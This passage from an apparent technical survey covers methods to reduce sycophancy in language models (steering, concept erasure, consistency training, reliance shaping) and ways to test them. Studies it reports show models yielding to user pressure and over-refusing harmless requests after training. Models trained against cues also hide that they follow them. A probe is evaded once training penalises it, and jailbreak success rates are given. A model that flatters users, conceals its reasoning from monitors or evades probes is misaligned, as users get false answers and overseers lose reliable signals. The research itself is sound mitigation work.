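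Ma and colleagues searched for steering settings that avoid this trade-off on TruthfulQA. They called a setting selective if the model gave up correct answers no more often than before and corrected more wrong ones, whether the evidence came from a reference note or the user. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of giving up correct answers fell by 9.4 percentage points, while corrections rose by 4.5 points with a reference note and 1.5 with a user's note. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate of giving up correct answers fell by 10.3 points, and corrections rose by 6.2 points with a reference note and 9.9 with a user's note. In Qwen3-8B, even the best setting did not make the model give in to pressure less often.

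These are the best results from a sweep over many settings, so they show the most that steering can achieve. Making the pressure and evidence directions perpendicular increased the total number of selective settings, but it did not help consistently across models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of selective settings fell from two to one, and Gemma's best result came from the original directions. A researcher would have to repeat the search for each new model and check the chosen setting on new questions.

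*Room to Reconsider* (2026) extends Buchan's finding to self-correction and reports that the size of the effect depends on how much the model may write before answering. When a model can reason before answering, even a challenge that contains no evidence can prompt it to find its own mistake. Blocking the influence of "Are you sure?" could therefore prevent more corrections in a model that reasons at length than in one that must answer with a single letter.

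An edit that suppresses flattery might also suppress deserved praise, such as telling users that they have found a real error or done good work. No known study measures this. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered praise almost independently of agreement, but they counted exaggerated praise of the user whether or not the user was right, and did not separate deserved from undeserved praise.

### When style and truth share attention heads

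An edit can damage truthfulness even when its target has nothing to do with facts. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen1.5-14B-Chat to write in the style of Shakespeare or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. One question asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans. The correct answer is that none can, but the model steered toward Shakespearean English credited parrots, magpies and canaries with some ability at arithmetic.

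In the experiment with the Chinese style, 68.1% of the unedited model's answers were both true and informative. Four earlier steering methods imposed the style but reduced this to between 10% and 31%. A fifth kept it at 59.7% but hardly changed the style. Shen and colleagues call the loss "stylization-induced truthfulness collapse".

They trace it to attention heads that carry information about both style and truth. For each head, they computed the average difference in activations between styled and ordinary answers, and the average difference between true and false answers. These two directions overlapped more in heads sensitive to both style and truth than in other heads. Steering such a head toward a style therefore also moves its activations along the truth direction.

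Their remedy, orthogonal deflation, separates the two sets of directions in each shared head:

1. Find the K directions that best capture the differences between styled and ordinary answers, and make them the columns of a matrix V.
2. Multiply the differences between true and false answers by I − VVᵀ, which removes everything that lies along the style directions.
3. Find the K main directions in what remains, and use these for truth.
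4. Steer toward the style along the first set and toward truth along the second, adjusting the strength for each token.

With the full method, 50.0% of answers in the Chinese style were true and informative, compared with 31.9% without separating the directions (steps 1 to 3). The full method still scored 18 points below the unedited model, even though it also steered toward truth.

Shen and colleagues argue that the separation itself discards little truth information, a share of about K/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This assumes that the truth directions overlap with the style directions no more than random ones would, which is doubtful because they selected heads where the two overlap. Even by their formula, the separation would discard about half of the truth information in this model, since each head outputs 128 numbers and the best results came with K = 64.

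Step 2 gives priority to style, because it removes from the truth directions whatever they share with style. To protect truth, an approval edit would need to reverse this order, removing the truth directions from the approval directions and erasing only what is left. Some approval information would then survive along the truth directions, where it could still affect the model's judgement. For example, if an approval direction and a truth direction have a cosine of 0.6, the difference between approved and disapproved claims would keep 60% of its original length.

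### Erasing more layers and broader concepts

Erasing a concept from every layer, known as scrubbing, can make a language model much worse at predicting text. In the original scrubbing experiments, *LEACE* measured this effect in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised this figure from 0.69 to 1.73, so the model typically assigned each byte about half the probability it had before. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left the figure at 0.69, which shows that the damage came from which directions were removed, not how many.

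The choice of erasure method also mattered. SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection when a concept has only two values, raised the figure to 3.24. This is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting tokens from their frequency alone, without context. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models, but it still left the two largest models in the open Pythia family worse than the frequency baseline.

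These 2023 results concern a property that nearly every prediction depends on. Approval is much narrower, so scrubbing it should harm predictions less, but no one has measured the effect. Erasing at a single layer also did much less damage. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer changed predictions only mildly up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, applied LEACE to a broader concept, politics. They fitted the eraser to 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts on other taboo subjects, then tested whether models still refused to answer political questions. Refusals fell from 63% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo 7B. LlamaGuard 3, a model that writes verdicts on whether a text is safe, stopped producing usable output. PromptGuard, a classifier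 for malicious prompts, flagged 95.9% of the prompts before the edit and 95.7% after.

A linear edit can thus change one model's behaviour greatly, break another model and barely affect a third. Fewer refusals do not mean better answers, because Yadav and colleagues' refusal rate leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical replies and could fall even if the edit made the model less coherent. They also did not measure factual accuracy. Some of the prompts asked for harmful content, which a model should refuse whether or not it concerns politics.

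An edit for sycophancy could change refusals by accident. Buchan cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that steering vectors for apparently harmless behaviours, including sycophancy, changed the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The cosine between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the size of the change.

### The limit on perfect erasure

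Some loss of truthfulness would occur even with an ideal eraser. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, worked out how much information an eraser can keep if it removes a concept completely. In their notation, X is the original activation, A is the concept and Z = f(X) is the edited activation (earlier sections used Z for approval). Erasure is perfect when

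I(Z; A) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity contains about another. If it is zero, no reader, linear or nonlinear, can extract any information about A from Z.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a perfect eraser can keep at most

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains for someone who knows A. The proof is short. The eraser computes Z from X alone, so A adds nothing to what X reveals about Z, and I(Z; X) equals I(Z; X, A). This splits into I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A). The first term is zero, and the second cannot exceed H(X | A).

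Similar steps give a limit for truth, T:

I(Z; T) ≤ I(Z; A) + I(Z; T | A) ≤ H(T | A)

If half of all claims are true and approval is unrelated to truth, H(T | A) is 1 bit, which is all the information there is about whether a claim is true, so the limit causes no loss. If truth and approval agree for 80% of claims, as in the earlier worked example, H(T | A) falls to 0.72 bits. At 95% agreement it is 0.29 bits, and if users approve of exactly the true claims, it is zero.

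The actual maximum can be even lower. Suppose activations record truth and approval without noise, and the two agree for 80% of claims. The best perfect eraser would label 20% of claims "true", 20% "false" and 60% "the user is right". Each label would be equally common among approved and disapproved claims, so the labels would carry no information about approval. But a reader who didn't know the user's opinion could only guess whether a claim in the last group was true. The labels therefore carry 0.4 bits about truth and allow at most 70% accuracy. An eraser that only had to remove approval information among true claims and among false claims, taken separately, would allow 100%.

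By the same inequality, an eraser that keeps the full bit of information about truth must leave at least 0.28 bits about approval. This equals the information that truth carries about approval in this example, the kind of leakage that He and colleagues call imputation.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also construct erasers that can reach their limit. If the distributions of activations for approved and disapproved claims differ only in which points have which probabilities, the eraser maps each group one-to-one onto the same set of outputs. On artificial data, these erasers kept as much information as the theory allows, while LEACE and INLP left the concept readable and two nonlinear methods destroyed much of the other information.

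But an eraser can reach the limit and still be useless for truthfulness. Any one-to-one mapping with matching probabilities reaches it, including one that sends an approved truth and a disapproved falsehood to the same output. Someone who knew whether the user approved could recover the original activation exactly, but a later layer that received only the output could not tell whether the claim was true.

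## Training a model not to rely on approval

An eraser is meant to remove information about approval from a finished model's representations, but the model's later layers still use whatever information reaches them. The main alternative is to train the model further so that it doesn't rely on information about approval, even if its representations still contain it.

### Consistency training

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give an example that leads to a pair like this:

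- Clean prompt: "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4"
- Wrapped prompt: the same text, preceded by "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
- Target: the model's own reply to the clean prompt, such as "(B)"

Nobody has to label the correct answer, because the training target is the model's own answer to the clean question. But if that answer is wrong, training teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output. It is ordinary fine-tuning on the target reply y, with the loss

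L_BCT = −log π_θ(y | x_wrapped)

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives reply y to prompt x. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares activations instead:

L_ACT = average over layers l and tokens t of |h_θ,l,t(x_wrapped) − h_θ₀,l,t(x_clean)|²

Here h is the activation and θ₀ is the weights before training, which stay frozen. The average covers only the text that follows the cue in both prompts, in this case the question and its options, because matching every token made training unstable. If the user's opinion came last, ACT would have almost nothing to compare.

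ACT trains a model to produce the activations that patching would give it. Irpan and colleagues first patched Gemma 2 2B's activations from the clean prompt into the wrapped one. The untrained model avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. Patching every layer raised this rate to 86%, but patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%, so an edit at one layer leaves much of the cue's influence in place. ACT raised the rate to 64%, achieving about two fifths of the improvement from patching every layer.

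The table shows two results for each model on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions: how often it avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and its accuracy without suggestions. None of the training pairs came from MMLU.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
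| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The two methods did about equally well in the Gemma models. The gains were much smaller in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the study. BCT improved resistance by 3.2 points. ACT improved it by only 0.7 points, which was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

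The results depend on using fresh replies as training targets. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed users' suggestions more often.

BCT and ACT differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT and to 95.2% after ACT. The two methods also changed the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though it made the answers more alike.

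### Matching attention, MLP activations and answer rates

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to two other parts of the model. In attention consistency training (AttCT), the loss measures how much each attention head's distribution of attention over earlier tokens differs between the two prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the values inside each MLP, and its loss is one minus their cosine similarity. It keeps the MLP weights frozen, so training can lower the loss only by changing what the MLPs receive from attention.

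Averaged over five models, both methods reduced sycophancy substantially more than BCT did on cues held out from training. But matching internal states can also backfire. Gemma 3 27B tends to write replies that sound distressed when a user repeatedly rejects its work. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT all made them more common.

BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning the user's suggestion while still following it, because the training target is a complete reply to a prompt without a cue and so never mentions one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. On questions where a cue had switched the answer, the models' written reasoning referred to the cue much less often after BCT.

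Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), controls only how often the model picks the suggested answer. It samples 128 replies with the cue and 128 without it, then gives each reply to the cued prompt a reward of

rᵢ = −(p − p_ref)(Tᵢ − p)

where p is the share of cued replies that pick the suggested answer, p_ref is the same share without the cue, and Tᵢ is 1 if reply i picks that answer and 0 if not. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. A reply that follows the suggestion then gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the second kind more common until the shares match. The reasoning before the answer doesn't enter the reward.

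BCT worked better than RMCT on the kind of cue used in training. On other kinds, RMCT did as well as BCT in Llama and better in GPT-OSS, where BCT did not improve results on average. RMCT mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT used 256 samples per question, or about 16,000 generated replies in total.

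### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

These studies tested only cues that named a wrong answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) also tested cues that named the correct answer. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question, and about a fifth of the suggestions were correct.

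All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. Before training, Gemma adopted them on 49% of the questions it could answer correctly on its own. After training, it adopted them on 9% with RMCT, the lowest rate, and 26% with AttCT, the highest. Llama's rate fell from 55.5% to 4% with RMCT, the lowest, and 35% with BCT, the highest. The methods did less to change the influence of five other kinds of cue, such as a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, and in Llama, BCT had no effect on average. Accuracy without cues fell by at most 5 points.

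Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The second and third columns of the table show how often the model followed each kind of suggestion before and after training, when the suggestion came before the answer options. The last two columns cover questions the model could answer correctly, and show how much of the influence of wrong suggestions training removed when the suggestion came at the start or end of the prompt.

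| Model and method | Follows correct suggestion | Follows wrong suggestion | Influence removed, start | Influence removed, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
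| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Before running the experiments, the researchers had predicted that every method would make the models less likely to accept correct answers. They added the comparison on identical questions later, as an exploratory analysis.

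The protection was also much weaker when the suggestion came after the answer options. After BCT, Llama followed suggestions at the end of the prompt more often than it had before training. Such suggestions are more persuasive to begin with, but the gap remained among suggestions that had influenced untrained Llama to a similar degree. ACT removed 82% of the influence of those placed before the options and 17% of the influence of those placed after.

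The effect of RMCT in Llama depended least on the cue's position. Its result in Gemma is weaker than it appears, because the trained model answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C. A stricter count that allows for this preference lowers the reduction from 38% to 10% when the cue is at the end of the prompt.

### Invariance without discernment

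A model that ignores the user's suggestion gives the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so it minimises all four losses whether or not the suggestion is correct. In BCT, some training pairs teach the model to reject correct suggestions. Of the 239 correct suggestions in the training data, 144 came with a target in which Gemma had chosen a different answer.

The figures for ACT in Llama allow a rough estimate of how training affects accuracy. Suppose the model can answer 55 of 100 questions by itself, and the user suggests an answer before the options. Before training, the model adopts about 39% of wrong suggestions on questions it knows and 66% of correct suggestions on those it doesn't. After training, these rates are about 8% and 18%. If users are right 20% of the time, whether or not the model knows the answer, training raises accuracy from about 44% to 53%. If they are right 80% of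 the time, training lowers it from about 74% to 61%. Training lowers accuracy once users are right more than about 45% of the time, but a test with only wrong suggestions would not show this loss.

Teaching a model to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones would be hard with these questions. When a model doesn't know the answer, it has little basis for judging a suggestion, and even the untrained models followed correct and wrong suggestions almost equally often. A model could still do better by using its own confidence, keeping its answer on questions it knows and deferring on those it doesn't.

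Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT that might have produced this behaviour. One sampled its targets from the model's answer probabilities after shifting them toward the suggestion, as if the user were right 80% of the time. The other trained only on correct answers. It kept the model's correct targets, replaced wrong ones with the suggestion when it was right, and dropped the remaining questions. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions than ordinary BCT did, but only because they weakened the overall effect of training.

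Placing the training cues at four different positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt in both models, but halved its strength at the start in Llama. Correct suggestions still lost their influence.

Training also left the mechanism that carries suggestions in place. Resetting a few attention heads to their values from the prompt without a cue corrected 60 to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, about the same share as in the untrained models. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. ACT and AttCT mostly changed the layers before these heads, which suggests that they reduce what the heads receive. This fits the poor results when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, since a late suggestion reaches the answer by a shorter route than the suggestions in training did.

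Rewarding correct answers directly may work better than rewarding consistency. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qian Wang and others trained models by reinforcement learning with cues that were correct half the time. The models kept their performance when the cue was right. But rewarding correct answers requires knowing them, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

### Penalising reliance during preference training

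Consistency training repairs a model that is already sycophantic. Reliance shaping, a method from Fel and colleagues, can instead keep a model from becoming more sycophantic while it learns from preferences.

They tested it on a case described in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), in which a user challenges a correct answer with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo-3-7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers before the preference stage (DPO) and 32% after it, a much larger rise than Yang and colleagues found on average with other tests.

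The cause was not visible in any single training example. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a factual correction by the user, and the model did not give in sycophantically in any of them. But in about half the data, the preferred replies all came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic, and OLMo apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

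Since the data could not be cleaned, Fel and colleagues changed what the model learned from it. DPO increases the preference margin s, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. They added a penalty for margins that depend on a sycophancy direction v:

L = L_DPO + λ · average of ν², where ν = (∇s·v)(z·v)

The position of the activation z along the direction is z·v. The gradient term ∇s·v measures how much the margin changes when the activation moves one unit along that direction. If z·v is 2 and ∇s·v is 0.3, their product ν is 0.6, which is roughly how much of the margin comes from sycophancy. The penalty for this example is 0.36λ. The model can avoid the penalty by making the margin insensitive to the direction, without losing the information.

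To find v, the researchers took OLMo before DPO, challenged its correct answers, and recorded layer 17 while it replied. The direction v is the difference between the mean over the 2,217 replies in which OLMo gave in and the mean over the 2,489 in which it kept its answer. The researchers then re-estimated v every 10 steps of a 975-step training run.

With a suitable penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while scores on six benchmarks of general ability improved about as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked in OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1. Filtering the data, lowering the reward for sycophantic examples and lowering the learning rate each reduced the benefits of DPO roughly in proportion to the sycophancy prevented. Preventative steering, which adds the sycophancy direction during training so that the weights don't have to learn it, came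 closer to matching reliance shaping.

Most of the change took place just before the penalised layer. When Fel and colleagues copied five adjacent layers from the shaped model into the ordinary DPO model, they recovered about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy.

The experiment is limited as evidence about truthfulness in two ways. First, the penalty only kept the model from giving in more often after DPO, so it still gave in about as often as before. Second, every challenge in the test opposed a correct answer, and the direction came only from conversations in which giving in was a mistake. The shaped models may therefore have become less willing to accept valid corrections, as the consistency-trained models did, and the six benchmarks might not show this.

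Reliance shaping could be made selective by applying the penalty to only some examples. Fel and colleagues made an image classifier's decision about a dog breed depend on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it was not. A similar rule for language models could penalise reliance on a user's opinion only when the user offers no evidence, though no known study has tried this.

### Why the direction has to be re-estimated

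A direction that represents approval at the start of training may not do so later. Fel and colleagues explain this with a small linear network that computes its output as w·PWx. The matrix W turns the input x into an activation, P projects out the unwanted direction, and w reads the result. Let a be the approval feature in the input, and Wₐ the column of W that writes it into the activation. Gradient descent changes this column at the rate

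dWₐ/dt = −(Pw) · E[δa]

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and E denotes the average over the training data. If approval helps to predict the training labels, removing it leaves errors that correlate with approval, so E[δa] is not zero. Training then writes approval back into the activation along Pw, the direction that the output already uses. The old trace along the removed direction receives no gradient and stays as it was.

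A penalty on a fixed direction has the same weakness. DINOv2, the image model trained to classify birds, began to represent the background along a new direction while the penalty still acted on the old one. Re-estimating the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%.

In the sycophancy experiment, however, both fixed and re-estimated directions worked. At the end of training, the original direction still separated giving in from holding firm with an AUROC of 0.931, down from 0.981, so the representation had moved only a little. Longer training, or data that rewards agreement more strongly, might move it further.

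### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, projects a concept's direction out of a model's activations during training, so the model has to learn new behaviour without that direction. A developer could project out an approval direction during preference training to discourage the model from learning to agree.

The analysis above applies to this method, since a model can learn to represent the concept elsewhere if the projection stays fixed while earlier layers train. Refitting the projection can also remove legitimate features. When Fel and colleagues refitted it only every 20 to 100 steps in their small nonlinear network, the unwanted feature returned between refits along directions that the network also used for legitimate features, and each new projection removed some of both. Accuracy fell to about 50%, well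 below what was possible without the unwanted feature. Similarly, if approval returned along a truth direction, the next projection would remove some of the model's representation of truth.

With DINOv2, fixed projections and penalties worked about equally well when the layers before them were frozen. When all layers were trainable and the intervention was at layer 9, the penalties did better, reaching 86 to 94% accuracy on the hardest combination. The bird experiment is a severe test because the background predicted every training label. Concept ablation may do better where the unwanted concept is less useful for the training task.

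### Choosing between training and editing

Editing is faster to try, since a researcher can fit mean projection to an open model in minutes. BCT needs a few thousand pairs and one pass of fine-tuning, but no access to activations, so it works through a commercial fine-tuning service. Reliance shaping mainly suits developers who run their own preference training, since it needs gradients inside the model at every step. The training methods add no computation when the model runs, whereas an inserted eraser has to process every activation it edits.

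An eraser is also easier to undo than training because a developer can switch it off for a single prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained adapters, which are small matrices that sit alongside the original weights. A developer can remove an adapter later, but it affects every prompt while it is in place. In 48 of 51 trained models, rounding during the merge of the adapter into the original weights changed the results by more than the researchers' preset tolerance.

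Training can change every route by which an opinion affects the answer, while an eraser acts at only one layer. But consistency training mostly protected against cues of the same kinds, and in the same positions, as those in the training data. Later training can also weaken this protection. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, every consistency-trained model followed suggestions more often, although so did the models without consistency training.

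Developers can notice a badly fitted eraser more easily than a flaw in consistency training. An eraser fitted to the wrong data weakens the truth signal, which lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, and a probe can often find the approval information the eraser missed. A consistency-trained model can keep its accuracy on ordinary questions, resist every wrong suggestion in the test and stop mentioning suggestions in its reasoning. It may still follow suggestions that come at the end of the prompt and reject users who are right.

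## How to test a claim of invariance

A tester should ask the edited or retrained model the same questions in many formats, varying only the user's opinion within each format, and compare its answers with the original model's. If the developer also claims that the edit erased approval, the tester should check that probes can't detect approval in the model's representations. A claim that the model doesn't rely on approval can be true even if probes still detect it.

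This procedure covers only the user's approval, not the model's own evaluation of a claim.

### Known and unsure questions

The test begins with factual questions that the original model answers correctly when they are asked neutrally. One correct answer is weak evidence, because the model may answer differently next time. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked commercial models for verdicts on 240 moral vignettes, 21 times each. Even 21 matching answers leave some doubt, because a model that gives the other answer 13% of the time would still produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a 5% rate with the same confidence takes 59 matching answers.

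Questions that the model answers inconsistently form a separate, unsure set. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on vignettes where at least 4 of the model's 21 answers disagreed with the rest than on those where all 21 agreed. A single average over both sets would depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the tester included.

The tester should choose both sets using the original model, use the same sets for the edited model, and collect new answers for the test. If each model had its own set of known facts, the edited model would not be tested on any fact the edit had erased. If the tester reused the answers from the selection, the original model would score 100% on known facts, because those facts were chosen for its correct answers.

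Each prompt also needs several sampled answers. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model gives in on 20% of samples, its most likely answer is still to stand firm, so a test that records only that answer would put the rate of giving in at 0%. They drew 20 samples per prompt. Blank and colleagues recorded only the most likely reply in their test of 1,000 questions, so they could have missed such a tendency.

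### Crossing truth with approval

The test should include a true and a false claim about each fact, and present each claim in three versions, in which the user endorses it, rejects it or says nothing about it.

| Claim | User endorses it | User rejects it | User says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "Helium has two protons" | Correct cue | Wrong cue | No cue |
| False: "Helium has one proton" | Wrong cue | Correct cue | No cue |

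An invariant model gives the same verdict in every column of a row. A model that has merely become more contrary rejects more true claims in every column, including the column without an opinion.

A test that covers only one side of a question can also find sycophancy where there is none. In Buchan's experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies. But it disagreed roughly as often with a user who said the opposite, so it had a stable preference for books.

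The tester should ask "Is this true?" about half of the claims and "Is this false?" about the other half, because pressure can make a model say "no" more often, whether "no" rejects the claim or accepts it. Huang and Zhang asked six models yes/no questions about arithmetic in two opposite phrasings. A fairly confident opposing opinion lowered the sum of the "yes" rates for the two phrasings by 13.5 points on average. In a test with only one phrasing, about half of that shift would look like a change in the model's verdict.

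A test should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. SycEval, a benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, includes both in its overall rate of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this counts a valid correction as a failure. An overall rate would also have hidden a difference between two models in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test. An opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points, mainly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

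### Varying the format

The tester should vary four features of the prompt:

- Wording: how the user states the opinion, and how confident or expert they sound.
- Position: before the question, just before the answer options, just after them, or at the end of the prompt.
- Turns: a single message, a challenge after the model has answered, and a longer conversation.
- Content: a named answer, a content-free challenge such as "Are you sure?", and a challenge that gives real evidence, which should still change the model's mind.

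Experiments have separated several of these features. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) varies the speaker, credibility, stance and position of a suggestion while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the answer the user proposes.

A test of invariance should report results for stated opinions and content-free challenges separately. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how much each kind of pressure moved them on the moral vignettes, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved 38 points in response to a fairly confident opinion and 5 in response to a mild challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22.

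In a conversation with several turns, the control should omit only the user's pushback and still include the request for a second answer. Models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on up to 26% of the longer arithmetic problems without any pushback, and a raw count of changed answers would wrongly attribute those changes to pushback.

Small differences between prompts can reverse a result. SycEval reported that models give in more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues noticed that in the two weakest of SycEval's four kinds of objection, only the early version named an answer. When an objection named an answer, the share of replies giving that answer rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, three of five model setups gave in more often to the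 late objection.

The position of a formatting instruction can matter too. The same researchers instructed models to reply with a single letter. When they moved this instruction from the objection to the question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B about 8 points less often. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, although each effect on its own was less certain.

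The test should include formats that were absent from the data used to fit the eraser or train the model. For example, if those data contain only opinions stated before the question, the test should include opinions stated after the answer options and challenges in a second turn. In the consistency-training experiments by Gupta and colleagues, most of the protection disappeared when the suggestion moved after the options. The tester should also keep all versions of a question together, in either the fitting data or the test data, so that new wordings don't just repeat facts used in fitting.

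### Why a probe at chance proves little

Developers often support a claim of erasure by showing that a linear probe can no longer detect approval. LEACE guarantees this result on the data used to fit it, because the best linear probe then gives every claim the same score and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This would be true even if the eraser failed completely on new data.

In an experiment on facial attributes by He and colleagues, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair of attributes and every model. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. The tester therefore needs separate sets of questions for fitting the eraser, training the probes and making the final measurement.

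A probe can also score near chance on new data because it had too few training examples. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in models of different sizes. Their formula for the AUROC with D labelled examples can be written as

AUROC = 0.5 + (best AUROC − 0.5) × D / (D + D₀)

where D₀ is the number of examples that brings a probe halfway from chance to its best performance. For one type of probe, D₀ was 8,200 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 in one with 72 billion. In the smaller model, the best AUROC was about 0.82, but the formula gives only 0.52 with 500 examples. To rule out this explanation, a tester can train the same probe on the original model's activations with the same number of examples. If it fails there too, its failure after the edit is uninformative.

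### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each of which lets more of the original probe change. The table applies them to approval.

| Level | Test | What it means if approval is detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reuse | The original linear probe, unchanged | Approval remains readable with the old probe |
| 2. Linear refit | A new linear probe at the same layer | Approval remains in linear form, perhaps along a new direction |
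| 3. Nonlinear refit | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | Approval remains, perhaps only in nonlinear form |
| 4. Different layer | A probe at another layer | Approval is present elsewhere in the model |
| 5. Different model | A separate model that judges the prompt or reply | The text itself reveals approval |

If a probe fails at one level, probes at the next level may still succeed. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to give fewer harmful answers by penalising the output of a harmfulness probe. After 400 updates, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Testing with nonlinear probes matters most after linear erasure, which can leave information that nonlinear probes can recover.

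For an eraser at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the tester should also probe later layers, where the user's opinion can return. The tester can also give a second model only the replies and ask it to guess which side the user took. The second model shouldn't see the prompt, because it could easily find a stated opinion there whether or not the edit worked. If it guesses correctly more often than chance among claims of the same truth value, the user's opinion has affected the replies. The replies should contain only a verdict, since a full reply may legitimately mention the user's mistake.

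### Conditional AUROC

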